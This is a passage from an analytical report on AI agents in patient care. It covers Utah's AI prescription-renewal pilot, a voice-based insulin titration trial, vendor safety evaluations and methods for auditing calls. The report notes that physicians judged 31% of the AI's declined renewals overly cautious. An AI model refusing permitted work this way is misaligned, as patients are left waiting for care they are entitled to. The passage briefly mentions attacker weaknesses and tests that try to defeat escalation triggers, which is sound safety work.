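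The memorandum replies that doctors often lack this information too. Covering clinicians approve refills from a queue with limited review, and a Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. These are fair points, but the office also concedes that a full record matters most in long-term illness, which is what the chatbot handles. Missing context is a good reason to give the software the record, but it is a reason for human review only if the reviewer can see something the software couldn't.

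Nobody can examine a patient by chatbot or telephone. A doctor who approves refills from a list doesn't examine anyone either, so this kind of review can't make up for the missing examination. Regular visits can, and so can some home measurements, such as Daniel's glucose readings. An examination matters most when choosing a new drug, since the choice usually depends on a diagnosis.

Review is also supposed to stop an error before it does harm, and how urgent that is depends heavily on the drug. If a patient gets three more months of a cholesterol tablet he no longer needs, his doctor can usually stop it at the next visit with little harm done. Too much insulin can leave a patient unconscious within hours. Approval beforehand matters most when the harm would be quick or permanent. For slower harms, a check within a few days may work nearly as well.

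The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, keeps lists of high-alert medicines, which are especially likely to cause serious harm when used in error. They include insulin and blood thinners. Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs leaves out all injectables, including insulin, but contains several blood thinners. After members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards criticised some of the choices, the memorandum proposed new safeguards.

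| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeat | The AI may not renew them |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Questions about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new painkillers and planned procedures before every refill; any "yes" goes to a physician. The first refill lasts 30 days, with a physician visit around day 90 and a review twice a year |
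| Prednisone and similar steroids | The AI may not renew short courses; long-term users of prednisone see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

Most of these safeguards direct doctors' time to certain drugs, answers and dates, without requiring a doctor to read every renewal. It is also hard to draw up the list of drugs. The office says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it now wants a blood test for chlorthalidone. Several clinical experts reviewed the drugs before the launch, but this problem came up only after criticism from outside the project.

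### A smart speaker that adjusted insulin

The strongest evidence for letting a voice system change a dose comes from a small randomised trial at Stanford. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) studied 32 adults with type 2 diabetes from four primary care clinics. All needed to start or adjust once-daily basal (long-acting) insulin. Finding the right dose takes titration, which means changing it in steps according to measured results.

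Half the patients got usual care from their clinicians, plus a smart speaker that reminded them to fill in an online log. The other half got an Amazon smart speaker running the researchers' software. Before each patient could use it, their own clinician chose a starting insulin dose, a target range for glucose before breakfast, and rules for changing the dose. Each day the patient said, "Alexa, check in with clinical trial", and reported recent glucose readings and insulin use. The software then told the patient the next dose. The conversation took about two minutes, and clinicians could see the data at any time.

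| After eight weeks | Voice software (16 patients) | Usual care (16 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients who reached glucose control | 13 (81%) | 4 (25%) |
| Dose changes per patient | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin taken as instructed, according to patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
| Average change in glucose before breakfast | Down 46 mg/dL | Up 23 mg/dL |
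| Non-severe episodes of low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |
| Severe episodes of low or high blood sugar | 0 | 0 |

The researchers counted a dose as right once the patient's average morning glucose over three days had reached the target. The software changed doses between appointments. Its results didn't come from extra appointments, because patients in both groups saw a diabetes professional 1.3 times on average.

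A worked example shows what the software had to do. Suppose Daniel's clinician approves the following protocol, whose numbers are invented here and simpler than a real one:

- He starts at 16 units, with a target of 90 to 130 mg/dL.
- If his average over three mornings is above 130 and he has taken every dose, he adds 2 units.
- If any reading is below 70, he takes 4 units less, whatever the average.
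- He never goes above 40 units without speaking to the clinic.

Daniel reports 172, 165 and 158. The average is 165 and he has missed no doses, so his next dose is 16 + 2 = 18 units. Over the next three mornings he reports 148, 141 and 66. The average is now 118, which is inside the target and would have kept him on 18 units, but the separate rule for low readings takes priority, so his dose falls to 18 − 4 = 14 units.

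The condition about missed doses is just as important. If Daniel had skipped two injections, his high readings might only mean that he needed to take his current dose every day. Raising the dose could then cause dangerously low blood sugar once he stopped missing injections. The Stanford software also required strict conditions about glucose readings and missed insulin to be met before it changed a dose, and it had emergency rules for very high and very low readings.

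The system contained no language model. Speech recognition interpreted what patients said, and fixed rules based on the algorithms of two American endocrinology associations calculated the dose. Nayak and colleagues state that they did not design the technology to let AI titrate doses independently. Clinicians also changed the protocol once during the trial for four of the 16 patients, for example by setting a new target or maximum dose.

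The trial therefore supports letting software carry out a protocol that a clinician has reviewed, but not letting a language model work out doses on its own. Daniel's clinician can read the whole protocol before the first morning and object to any line of it. Nobody can review a language model's answers before it writes them, and it might suggest 18 units one day and 22 the next from the same three readings.

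### What 32 patients can't show

No patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but only 16 people used the software. Even if the true risk over eight weeks were 17%, a group of 16 would have a 5% chance of having no cases. Researchers would need to see no severe episodes among about 3,000 patients to rule out a risk above 0.1% with 95% confidence.

Even the similar counts of milder episodes are weak evidence. Patients with the software logged data on 50 of the 56 days, while some in usual care kept incomplete logs and may have left out low readings. The benefit could also be smaller than it looks, because glucose got worse in the usual-care group. And the trial didn't compare the smart speaker with an app, or with a nurse who applies the same protocol in weekly calls and might have done as well.

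The patients were also a selected group. The researchers screened 330 people, randomised 39 and enrolled 32, all of whom spoke English and could manage the equipment at home. The patients used a smart speaker in a room, so the results don't show how well the software would recognise a spoken dose over a telephone line.

Later research has tested more ambitious software. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found seven randomised trials published between 2020 and 2025. In one, at several Chinese hospitals, a machine-learning system recommended insulin doses for patients with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes, while senior endocrinologists set the doses for a comparison group. Over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6%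 with the specialists, so the software met the trial's standard for being no worse than the specialists. Low blood sugar was no more common with the software.

This trial is better evidence than Stanford's that software can choose a good dose, because it compared the software with an expert who adjusted insulin daily rather than with a clinic that patients visited about once. But doctors still decided whether to use the recommendations, and the patients were in specialist wards with staff nearby. The trial doesn't show what would happen if the system dosed people at home for months using readings they reported themselves.

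### The harm of waiting

Clinician review also causes harm that doesn't appear in incident reports. An ambulance crew will probably write it down if Daniel takes far too much insulin, but if his dose stays too low for a year because nobody had time to change it, the damage to his eyes and kidneys builds up slowly and no one reports an error. Nayak and colleagues note that clinics typically adjust insulin at visits three to six months apart. In their usual-care group, 12 of 16 patients hadn't reached blood sugar control after eight weeks.

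If a clinic had 500 patients on the Stanford software and wanted a clinician to approve each change, 7.3 changes per patient over eight weeks would mean about 456 approvals a week. At two minutes each, these would take 15 hours, and a change that came up on Friday evening might wait until Monday. The clinic could instead have the software make changes within the protocol and send staff only the low readings. At the trial's rate, there would be about 43 of those a week, and a nurse who spent ten minutes on each would need about seven hours.

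Some automated pumps already adjust insulin without anyone approving each dose, using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. In one of the trials that Rodrigues and colleagues review, six adults with type 1 diabetes used a pump system run by a small neural network for a week, and their glucose was too low only 1.6% of the time. A trial of six people can't establish that such a system is safe, but a pump can correct a mistake before it grows, because it gives tiny amounts and gets a new reading within minutes. A voice agent that talks to Daniel once a day, however, has to get a whole day's dose right using a number he read aloud.

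Delayed renewals also harm patients. A patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking a blood pressure tablet when the bottle is empty. The Utah office cites an estimate that links 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. His figure includes patients who can't afford the drug, whom a faster renewal wouldn't help.

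### Utah's trial of automatic renewals

Doctronic's system in Utah is a website where patients type to a chatbot rather than speak, so its results don't cover misheard drug names or doses. But it is a public test of whether software can take over the third act in the table, and anyone can read much of the paperwork.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months. A renewal works like this:

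1. The patient proves his or her identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label.
2. The software checks Surescripts. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
3. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
4. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point.
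5. The pharmacist sees that an AI produced the renewal and can send it back to a physician.

The AI may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the price as $4 per renewal.

Review becomes lighter in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every decision before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks every decision after it has gone. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Some news reports give different details. Becker's Hospital Review puts the first phase at 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the second phase will sample 10% of cases.

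The first phase covers 250 patients and a list of 190 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug. Since most requests will be for common drugs, physicians may not see any requests for some of the others before the phase ends. Even if they found no serious errors among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the true rate could still be about 0.24%. The founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. A rate of 0.24% would mean 48 serious errors among 20,000 patients.

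In May, the state published results from the first five months, as Fierce Healthcare reports. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information about the rest, which a second physician then reviewed. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate for 97% of all the recommendations. So for every 100 requests, the AI recommended about two renewals that neither physician found appropriate.

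The 97% figure is biased somewhat upward. The second physician saw only the recommendations that the first had questioned, so second opinions could only raise the figure. A fairer check would also have a second physician review a sample of the approved recommendations. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

When the AI declined a renewal and passed on a clinical question, physicians agreed in 69% of cases and called the other 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, the other founder, says the company can tune the system to approve more. That would spare some patients an unnecessary wait, but physicians would have to check the newly approved cases separately because the published agreement rates come from the more cautious version.

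The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, which includes an update from about three months in, mentions no serious incidents. Where physicians and the AI disagreed, Doctronic's analyses rated the risk "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that a determined attacker might use. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit to patients.

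In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of Utah's AI prescription pilot. They had learned of the agreement only after it was in place. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes the board's chair, Alan Smith, who feared that nothing would change "until we have some deaths". The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials answered that physicians were reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This is a good defence of the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about what comes after it.

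After seven months, physicians were still approving each renewal beforehand. Meanwhile, Utah has added other companies. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion renews psychiatric drugs, and its AI must pass a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October, Nolla and August AI also had pilots, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

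### Does a hurried reviewer add protection?

Utah's officials rely on physician review to make the first phase safe, but its effectiveness depends on how carefully the physicians do it. In the Chinese hospital trial, doctors adopted 98.9% of the software's insulin recommendations. The patients did well, so most of the advice was probably good, but the adoption rate doesn't show how closely the doctors checked it.

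Utah's physicians asked for more information about 9% of the recommended renewals, so they weren't approving everything automatically. It is less clear whether they prevented any harm. In most of these cases, the second physician thought the request was unnecessary. The published results describe no serious error that review stopped, though the sample was small and may not have contained any.

Physicians who hurry their reviews could miss more unsafe renewals. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 50 of 10,000 renewals are unsafe. If physicians spend three minutes on each renewal and catch 80% of the unsafe ones, they work 500 hours and miss 10. If they spend 20 seconds on each and catch only 20%, they work about 56 hours and miss 40.

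The second group could use its time better. If 35 of the 50 unsafe renewals were among the 1,000 riskiest requests, such as those for blood thinners or from patients who had just left hospital, physicians could spend three minutes on each of these and none on the others. That would take 50 hours and catch 28 unsafe renewals, leaving 22. Reviewing a tenth of the cases carefully would prevent more harm than glancing at all of them, as long as the clinic can tell in advance which cases are risky. The Utah office's safeguards for particular drugs are an attempt to do this.

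Clinician review is limited by what the AI provides, as well as by time. Utah's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the chatbot's questions didn't reveal that a patient was pregnant, the reviewers wouldn't know. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices advises that the second person in a double check should work separately, without knowing the first person's result. A reviewer who opens a summary ending in "renewal appropriate" already knows the AI's conclusion, which makes the review a much weaker check.

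As a partial remedy, the Utah office has proposed requiring Doctronic to recommend, on a patient's first or second visit to the site, that the patient either release their full medical record or book a free video appointment. Patients could decline both but would be asked why. The office rejected a stricter version that made one of the two compulsory, because it would shut out some of the patients who have the most trouble getting care. The proposal seems a reasonable compromise for most drugs on the list, but for blood thinners the office wants current laboratory results on file before a renewal goes out.

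### Who answers for a bad prescription?

Licensing and liability would be reasons for review even if the software never made a mistake. US states license people to prescribe, and California now bars clinics from letting AI perform licensed clinical functions on its own. Utah has instead suspended enforcement of some licensing rules for its pilots. Its agreement with Doctronic also protects physicians from professional discipline solely for having their names on the AI's renewals, provided they don't deal with the patient directly.

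Patients who are harmed can still sue, but the outcome is uncertain. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI, but the Utah office found that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice, denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office wants all three terms removed for renewals under the pilot.

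Having a doctor sign every prescription gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible, but it makes prescriptions safer only if the doctor has the time and information to refuse them. A doctor who spent 20 seconds on each renewal would sign 180 an hour and be answerable for errors that hardly anyone could find at that speed. It would be fairer to hold the company responsible for how its software performs, and the doctor for the protocol and the cases he or she examined.

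Federal device law may yet change the position too. When the pilot launched, the FDA declined to comment, saying the pilot was outside its purview. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reports that some experts disagree, and that Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

### When the AI asks and a physician decides

Diagnosis and treatment choice are harder to put into a protocol than insulin dosing. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes Google's test of g-AMIE, a version of the company's diagnostic AI that interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. It then sends its notes and a proposed diagnosis and plan to a primary care physician, who can correct them and must authorise the advice before the patient gets it. The physician needn't be present for the interview,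 so one doctor could oversee many patients without keeping any of them waiting mid-conversation.

The researchers compared g-AMIE with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care physicians with less than five years of independent practice. Both groups worked under the same restriction as g-AMIE. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. The overseeing physicians preferred to work with g-AMIE, and its interviews and the final, approved decisions received higher ratings.

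The comparison put the human clinicians at a disadvantage because they normally explain, advise and reassure as they go, but here they had to stop after taking a history. They hadn't trained for that, whereas g-AMIE had been built for it. The consultations were also simulated and took place in text, so they didn't test speech recognition, interruptions or a patient who is too breathless to talk for long. The overseeing physicians also didn't face the pressure of a full waiting room or a queue of 200 other cases, which is when they would be most likely to approve a case after only a glance.

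Still, the same arrangement could work for some calls. A voice agent could ask a patient about a sore knee in the evening, a physician could read the answers the next morning, and a nurse could call back with the physician's advice. The clinic would have to decide beforehand which answers can't wait until morning. For example, a patient with a sore knee and a fever may have an infected joint and needs a clinician that night.

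## How are these systems tested before launch and audited afterwards?

A clinic can set a rule that a patient with a sore knee and a fever mustn't wait until morning, but it still has to check whether its voice agent follows the rule. Before launch, developers usually test the agent by having clinicians play patients. After launch, someone has to review real calls, most of which go well and sound much alike.

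### Nurses playing patients

Hippocratic AI has published by far the largest test of this kind. According to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, 6,527 American clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, assessed 306,965 simulated interactions with the company's agent, or about 47 each. These covered routine follow-up, medicines, long-term illness and emergencies. The review had three tiers:

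1. The clinician who spoke to the agent flagged anything that seemed unsafe.
2. Specially trained nurses on the company's staff decided whether each concern was valid and how serious it was.
3. A physician in emergency medicine or primary care settled the complicated cases.

The company tested four successive versions and fixed faults as it went. The share of advice that was correct rose from about 80% to 99.58%. The share that could cause severe harm fell from 0.33% in an early version to 0.00%, and the share that could cause death fell from 0.05% to 0.00%.

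The improvement is believable, since a company that pays thousands of nurses to look for faults and then fixes them should end up with fewer. But the method probably undercounts errors, because only flagged calls reach the second tier, and later reviewers can dismiss a concern but can't add one that the first clinician missed. A nurse busy playing the patient may notice a wrong dose but miss that the agent never asked about chest pain. If the callers noticed only half of the errors, the true share of correct advice would be about 99.2%. The company could have estimated how many errors the callers missed by also sending a random sample of unflagged calls to the second tier.

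The confidence interval around the final figure, 99.53% to 99.63%, implies that roughly 64,000 of the calls tested the last version. Even if 0.00% means that none of those calls contained severely harmful advice, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 21,000. This is a strong result, but only for the kinds of calls nurses thought to make. A nurse playing a heart attack patient knows which symptoms matter and will usually mention them.

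The company's accounts of the test also differ. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, the 2025 preprint that the later paper cites, gives 6,234 clinicians and 99.38% correct advice for the last version, Polaris 3.0. For Polaris 1.0 it gives 96.79%, while a table in the later paper gives 93.23%. A revision of the study may explain some of these differences, and the general trend is the same in both papers. A more worrying discrepancy is that Hippocratic AI's *Clinical Research* page describes the 307,000 conversations as "real patient calls". They were test calls, as Munjal Shah, the chief executive, said when the company announced Polaris 3.0. No patients took part, so nobody could check afterwards whether any had come to harm.

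In a summary on the company's website, *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, Bhimani (2025) credits this method with allowing more than 95% of patient calls to run on "auto-pilot". Simulated calls alone can't justify that, so evidence from live calls is very important.

### Where 99.9% and 81% come from

Hippocratic AI claims 99.90% correct advice and no severe harm for Polaris 4 on live calls, but doesn't say how many of those calls its nurses and physicians reviewed. The number matters because the reported error rates are so low. For the specialist model that handles laboratory results and vital signs, the company gives an error rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000. At that rate, clinicians would have had to review about 200,000 calls to find even ten errors. Language models also score every call, but a scoring model that is wrong a few percent of the time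 can't measure an error rate of 0.005%.

Hippocratic AI's *Safest Healthcare* page claims that the company's agents are clinically safer than the average human clinician doing the same tasks. The human figure, 81.16% correct advice, almost certainly comes from the company's first technical report, *Polaris* (2024), because that report's results for human nurses match the newer figures to two decimal places in every category of harm. In that study, 60 nurses played patients in calls with other nurses, then answered a survey that asked, among other things, whether the advice they had heard was incorrect and how much harm it might do.

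The two figures are therefore not directly comparable. The 81.16% is for nurses in simulated calls, rated by the person on the other end of the line, while the 99.90% is for a much later AI system in calls with real patients, many of which may have been simple reminders. The "human clinicians" included no physicians.

The 2024 survey contains a fairer comparison, because nurses also played patients in calls with the first Polaris. They found nothing incorrect in 96.94% of those calls, so the AI did much better than the human nurses. But the raters knew when they were talking to an AI, and they were paid for their work on the company's own test. They also judged the human nurses slightly more effective overall (87.34%, against 85.66% for the AI), which is odd if almost a fifth of the human calls contained wrong advice. Perhaps many of the errors were trivial. The human nurses gave no severely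 harmful advice, whereas nurses rated 0.04% of the AI's calls that way and physicians 0.15%. With 3,475 conversations in total, each of these percentages probably represents one call, and the human nurses may have made too few calls for such a rare error to appear.

None of these figures covers what happened to patients after a call. For live calls, Hippocratic AI describes reviewing transcripts, escalation logs and incident reports, but does not describe systematically checking which patients later needed emergency care.

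### Tests by other people

No outside group seems to have published a replication of Hippocratic AI's test. *Evaluating a Medical-Grade Voice AI for Patient and Caregiver Guidance* used a similar method on a different agent. Nearly 1,000 nurses played patients or caregivers in more than 20,000 interactions and gave top ratings over 97% of the time. The interactions covered 30 scenarios, with about 670 interactions for each, so the agent may be reliable in those scenarios and still fail in others.

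Outsiders can find a serious fault without thousands of testers. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports a test of ChatGPT Health, a text service for consumers, with 60 scenarios from 21 specialties. Three physicians set the correct urgency for each scenario. The service's suicide alerts appeared more reliably for lower-risk users than for those who had described how they intended to hurt themselves. The result doesn't directly apply to voice agents, but an average over 300,000 mostly routine conversations could easily have hidden a pattern like this.

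A hospital could write 60 scenarios of its own, including some the agent isn't meant to handle. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* page lists hospice care, mental health disorders and children under two as outside its agents' scope. Parents will still ring a general hospital number about a feverish baby, so testers need to check whether the agent asks the child's age and then passes the call to a nurse.

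The hospital can also test parts of the agent on real calls without letting it speak. Poursoltan and colleagues call this silent deployment. The AI runs in the background, and nobody sees its output or uses it in care. For a voice agent, the escalation models could process calls that nurses are answering, and the hospital could compare the models' flags with the nurses' decisions. This would test the models on real accents, bad lines and vague complaints at almost no risk to callers, though the hospital would need to tell callers about the recording. Silent deployment can't test how well the agent asks questions, because the nurse is asking them.

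### What the record of a call should contain

Ruth, the 67-year-old who told the agent it felt like someone was sitting on her, got an appointment for Tuesday. Suppose an ambulance took her to hospital that night with a heart attack, and the clinic's safety team wants to know what went wrong.

| Record | What the team can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Audio, with Ruth and the agent on separate tracks | What she said and whether she sounded breathless |
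| The transcript that the model received, with times and confidence scores | Whether speech recognition lost or changed her words |
| The exact version of each model, instruction and fixed rule | Whether a recent update caused the fault |
| The parts of her medical record that the software retrieved | Whether the agent had information about her heart disease |
| Every check that ran, its result and when it finished | Whether a specialist model missed the symptom or warned too late |
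| Drafts that a check changed or blocked | What the agent nearly told her |
| Each tool call and the reply from the other system | What the agent booked and when |
| Attempts to transfer the call | Whether a nurse's phone rang and anyone answered |
| Events after the call | Callbacks, complaints and hospital visits |

Poursoltan and colleagues recommend several of these for patient-facing agents, including recordings or transcripts, missed or delayed escalations, staff follow-up and where the patient ended up. The versions and the checks are just as important for repairing a fault. If a specialist model detected Ruth's heart attack and the booking still went through, engineers need to fix the rule that blocks bookings. If no model detected it, they need to improve the models instead.

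To audit a call, the team needs the transcript that the model received during it. Some systems make a more accurate transcript afterwards, with more time and the whole recording available. If the clinic stores only the later version, it may include a symptom that the live transcript left out, and the team will wrongly conclude that the checks failed to catch it. The log also has to contain the agent's actual replies, because a language model may answer differently when engineers replay the call.

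The nurse who takes over a call needs a summary within seconds, a safety reviewer needs the full record, and engineers can often work with logs that leave out names and dates of birth. HIPAA limits most uses of a patient's information to the minimum necessary. It also requires systems that hold electronic health information to record activity, so the clinic should be able to see who has opened Ruth's recording.

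Ruth may want it too. HIPAA gives patients a right to copies of records that a clinic uses to make decisions about them, normally within 30 days. This probably includes a transcript that a nurse relied on. European data protection law gives a similar right, usually within a month. If the vendor stores the recordings, the contract should let the clinic retrieve them quickly, even after it changes vendors.

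Privacy is a better reason than cost to delete recordings early, because a stolen archive would reveal patients' voices, illnesses and dates of birth. Storage needs are modest. Telephone audio takes about 8,000 bytes a second, so a million five-minute calls fit into 2.4 terabytes, or about 4.8 with both speakers on separate tracks. In the United States, retention periods for medical records are mostly set by state law, not HIPAA. A clinic could keep transcripts, decisions and logs for as long as the medical record they belong to, delete routine audio after a year or two, and suspend deletion for any call under investigation. A very short period would be risky because some harm is slow to appear. If an agent gives a patient with a bleeding mole a routine appointment, the melanoma may not be discovered until long after a 90-day limit has passed.

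### Searching for rare harm

Suppose reviewers listen to 10,000 randomly chosen calls and find no harmful ones. The highest true rate *p* that would still give them a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

If 0.03% of calls were harmful, an agent that handles a million calls a year would have 300 harmful calls annually. Ten thousand clean calls are therefore good evidence against common faults, but not against rare ones.

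Now suppose that a year's calls include exactly ten harmful ones, and reviewers check a random 2.5% of all calls. Each harmful call has a 97.5% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.975^10 ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

In about four years out of five, the audit would find none of the ten harmful calls. Reviewers would need to check about 26% of all calls to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Both calculations also assume that reviewers recognise a harmful call when they hear it.

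Hippocratic AI audits a sample of the forms that its agents fill in from conversations. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* reports that experts re-checked every form field in a random 2.5% of production calls, with a mix of uses and call lengths. In two periods in late 2025, they corrected 0.117% and 0.17% of fields, and found at least one error in 0.58% and 0.44% of calls. Speech recognition or other surrounding software caused the errors in 60% of the faulty calls, and the form-filling model caused the rest.

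This is a good audit for its purpose, since an error that occurs in one call out of 200 will turn up many times in a sample of that size. But it might not detect clinical harm. If Ruth's booking form has fields for the date, the doctor and a phone number, all three could be correct even if the form doesn't mention her chest.

A clinic has several other ways to choose calls for review.

| Method | Calls that people review | What it tends to miss |
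|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A fixed share of all calls | Most rare harms |
| Review of flagged calls | Calls that the agent escalated or a check marked | Faults that no layer detected |
| Automated scoring | Calls to which a language model gives a low score | Errors that the scoring model doesn't recognise, and words missing from the transcript |
| Incident reports | Calls that a patient or member of staff complained about | Harm that nobody connected with the call |
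| Hospital records | Calls followed within days by an emergency visit or a death | Patients who went elsewhere, and harm that takes months |

Ruth's call raised no flag and ended with a successful booking, so a review of flagged calls would miss it. Comparing the hospital's emergency records with the call log every week would find it, but reviewers would have to exclude the many emergency visits by older patients that are unrelated to a recent call. The comparison is still valuable because it doesn't depend on the agent to detect its own mistakes.

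Reviewers can also concentrate on riskier calls. Reviewing 2.5% of a million scheduling calls, or 25,000, would take one person a little over a working year at five minutes each. If ten of the million calls were harmful, a random sample of 25,000 would include 0.25 of them on average. But callers mention a symptom in 2.74% of Hippocratic AI's scheduling calls, or 27,400 in a million. If eight of the ten harmful calls were in that group and reviewers listened to 20,000 calls from it, those would include about six of the eight. They could use the remaining 5,000 reviews on a random sample of the other calls, because the first group won't include calls where speech recognition missed the symptom.

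Automated scoring can cover every call. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared a language model with physician reviewers on 1,285 interactions between an AI and surgical patients at two Mayo Clinic sites. The model and the physicians agreed 93.1% of the time when sorting the interactions into four categories. When judging only whether a response was correct, the model identified 90.2% of the incorrect responses and wrongly rejected 5.4% of the correct ones. If these rates held for 10,000 calls with ten bad ones, the model would find nine of the bad calls and wrongly flag about 540 good ones. People would have to review about 550 calls to find the nine, but a random sample of that size would probably include one bad call or none. Real calls could easily be harder to score.

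Human reviewers also make mistakes, so someone should check their work. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a study of an AI tool for clinicians in Kenya, in which a panel reviewed 1,469 patient visits. A second reviewer scored a random 10% of the visits without seeing the first reviewer's scores. To limit fatigue, the researchers also assigned cases in batches of 30, with a maximum of six batches per reviewer. A clinic could copy both measures with few extra resources. If two nurses often disagree about whether the agent should have transferred a call, the clinic has to settle its own standard before it can judge the agent.

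### Why a popular agent may not be safe

Most published studies of Hippocratic AI's agents in live use measure whether patients answer, talk and agree to what the agent proposes. In *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities in Colorectal Cancer*, the company's agent Ana called 1,878 patients who were due for bowel cancer screening and had no active online account with their health system. Ana offered to send them a kit that tests for hidden blood in the stool. The acceptance rate was 18.2% among Spanish speakers and 7.1% among English speakers. Spanish speakers were also more likely to answer, and their odds of accepting were still twice as high after adjustment for differences between the groups.

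This is encouraging because Spanish speakers have historically had lower screening rates, and most clinics don't have the staff to make so many calls in two languages. But the AI called every patient, so the study can't show whether it worked better than a letter or a call from a Spanish-speaking nurse. Some patients who accepted a kit may also not have returned it.

Suppose a patient tells the agent that she has noticed blood in her stool for a month. She needs a clinician to assess her symptoms, not just a routine screening kit. If the agent sends her the kit and ends the call, she counts as a success in the study, and she may rate the call ten out of ten. An agent that failed to recognise symptoms would therefore have the same acceptance rate as one that recognised them, or even a slightly higher one.

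The kidney study has a similar limit. It covered 5,590 older adults in 18 states whose blood pressure was being monitored at home. A single welcome call from the AI was associated with an increase in the call completion rate from 46.2% to 62.4%, and the longest calls grew from 205 to 431 seconds. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* credits this engagement with more reliable monitoring and faster follow-up of abnormal readings, but gives no figures for either. A kidney clinic would learn much more from those figures than from the length of the calls.

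Longer calls are hard to interpret. *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* studied an agent that refers back to earlier conversations, and each reference was associated with about two and a half more minutes of talk. Patients may have used that time to report new symptoms or just to chat. Their satisfaction did not change.

Satisfaction scores also leave out many people. WellSpan's agent called 1,627 patients to prepare them for a colonoscopy. Only 30.8% completed a full conversation, and 460 gave a rating, averaging 8.65 out of 10. People who hung up in frustration were probably less likely to rate the call. The calls were meant to help patients arrive with a bowel clean enough for the examination, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

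Engagement matters because an agent can't help patients who won't speak to it. Higher engagement also means that more patients rely on what the agent tells them, which makes any error more serious. At WellSpan, the agent called women with normal mammograms and reached 5,019. For calls like these, ordinary software could compare every spoken result with the radiologist's report, which would test safety directly without a satisfaction survey.

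### Who has to act on the findings

An audit protects patients only if someone acts on its findings. For example, if the safety team finds that the symptom rule doesn't recognise "someone's sitting on me", somebody has to add the phrase, test the change, and warn other hospitals that use the same agent. This work usually involves both the vendor and the clinic, and each may assume the other is doing it.

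Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI*, offer a framework for dividing up the risks. They convened a task force from industry, universities and clinical informatics, which worked through five examples. The framework is an unreviewed preprint and records what the experts agreed on, so it isn't evidence that the recommended measures work. It groups them into four levels:

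- **Agent:** checks on transcription, answers based on approved knowledge, compulsory checklists during conversations, tests for demographic bias, and attempts by testers to defeat the escalation triggers.
- **Data:** secure identity checks, good-quality data, shared technical standards and strict governance.
- **Patient:** equal access, a judgement about which patients the agent suits, and a clear route to a person.
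- **Clinician:** alerts in order of priority, agreed liability, results that fit into normal work, and the authority to overrule the AI.

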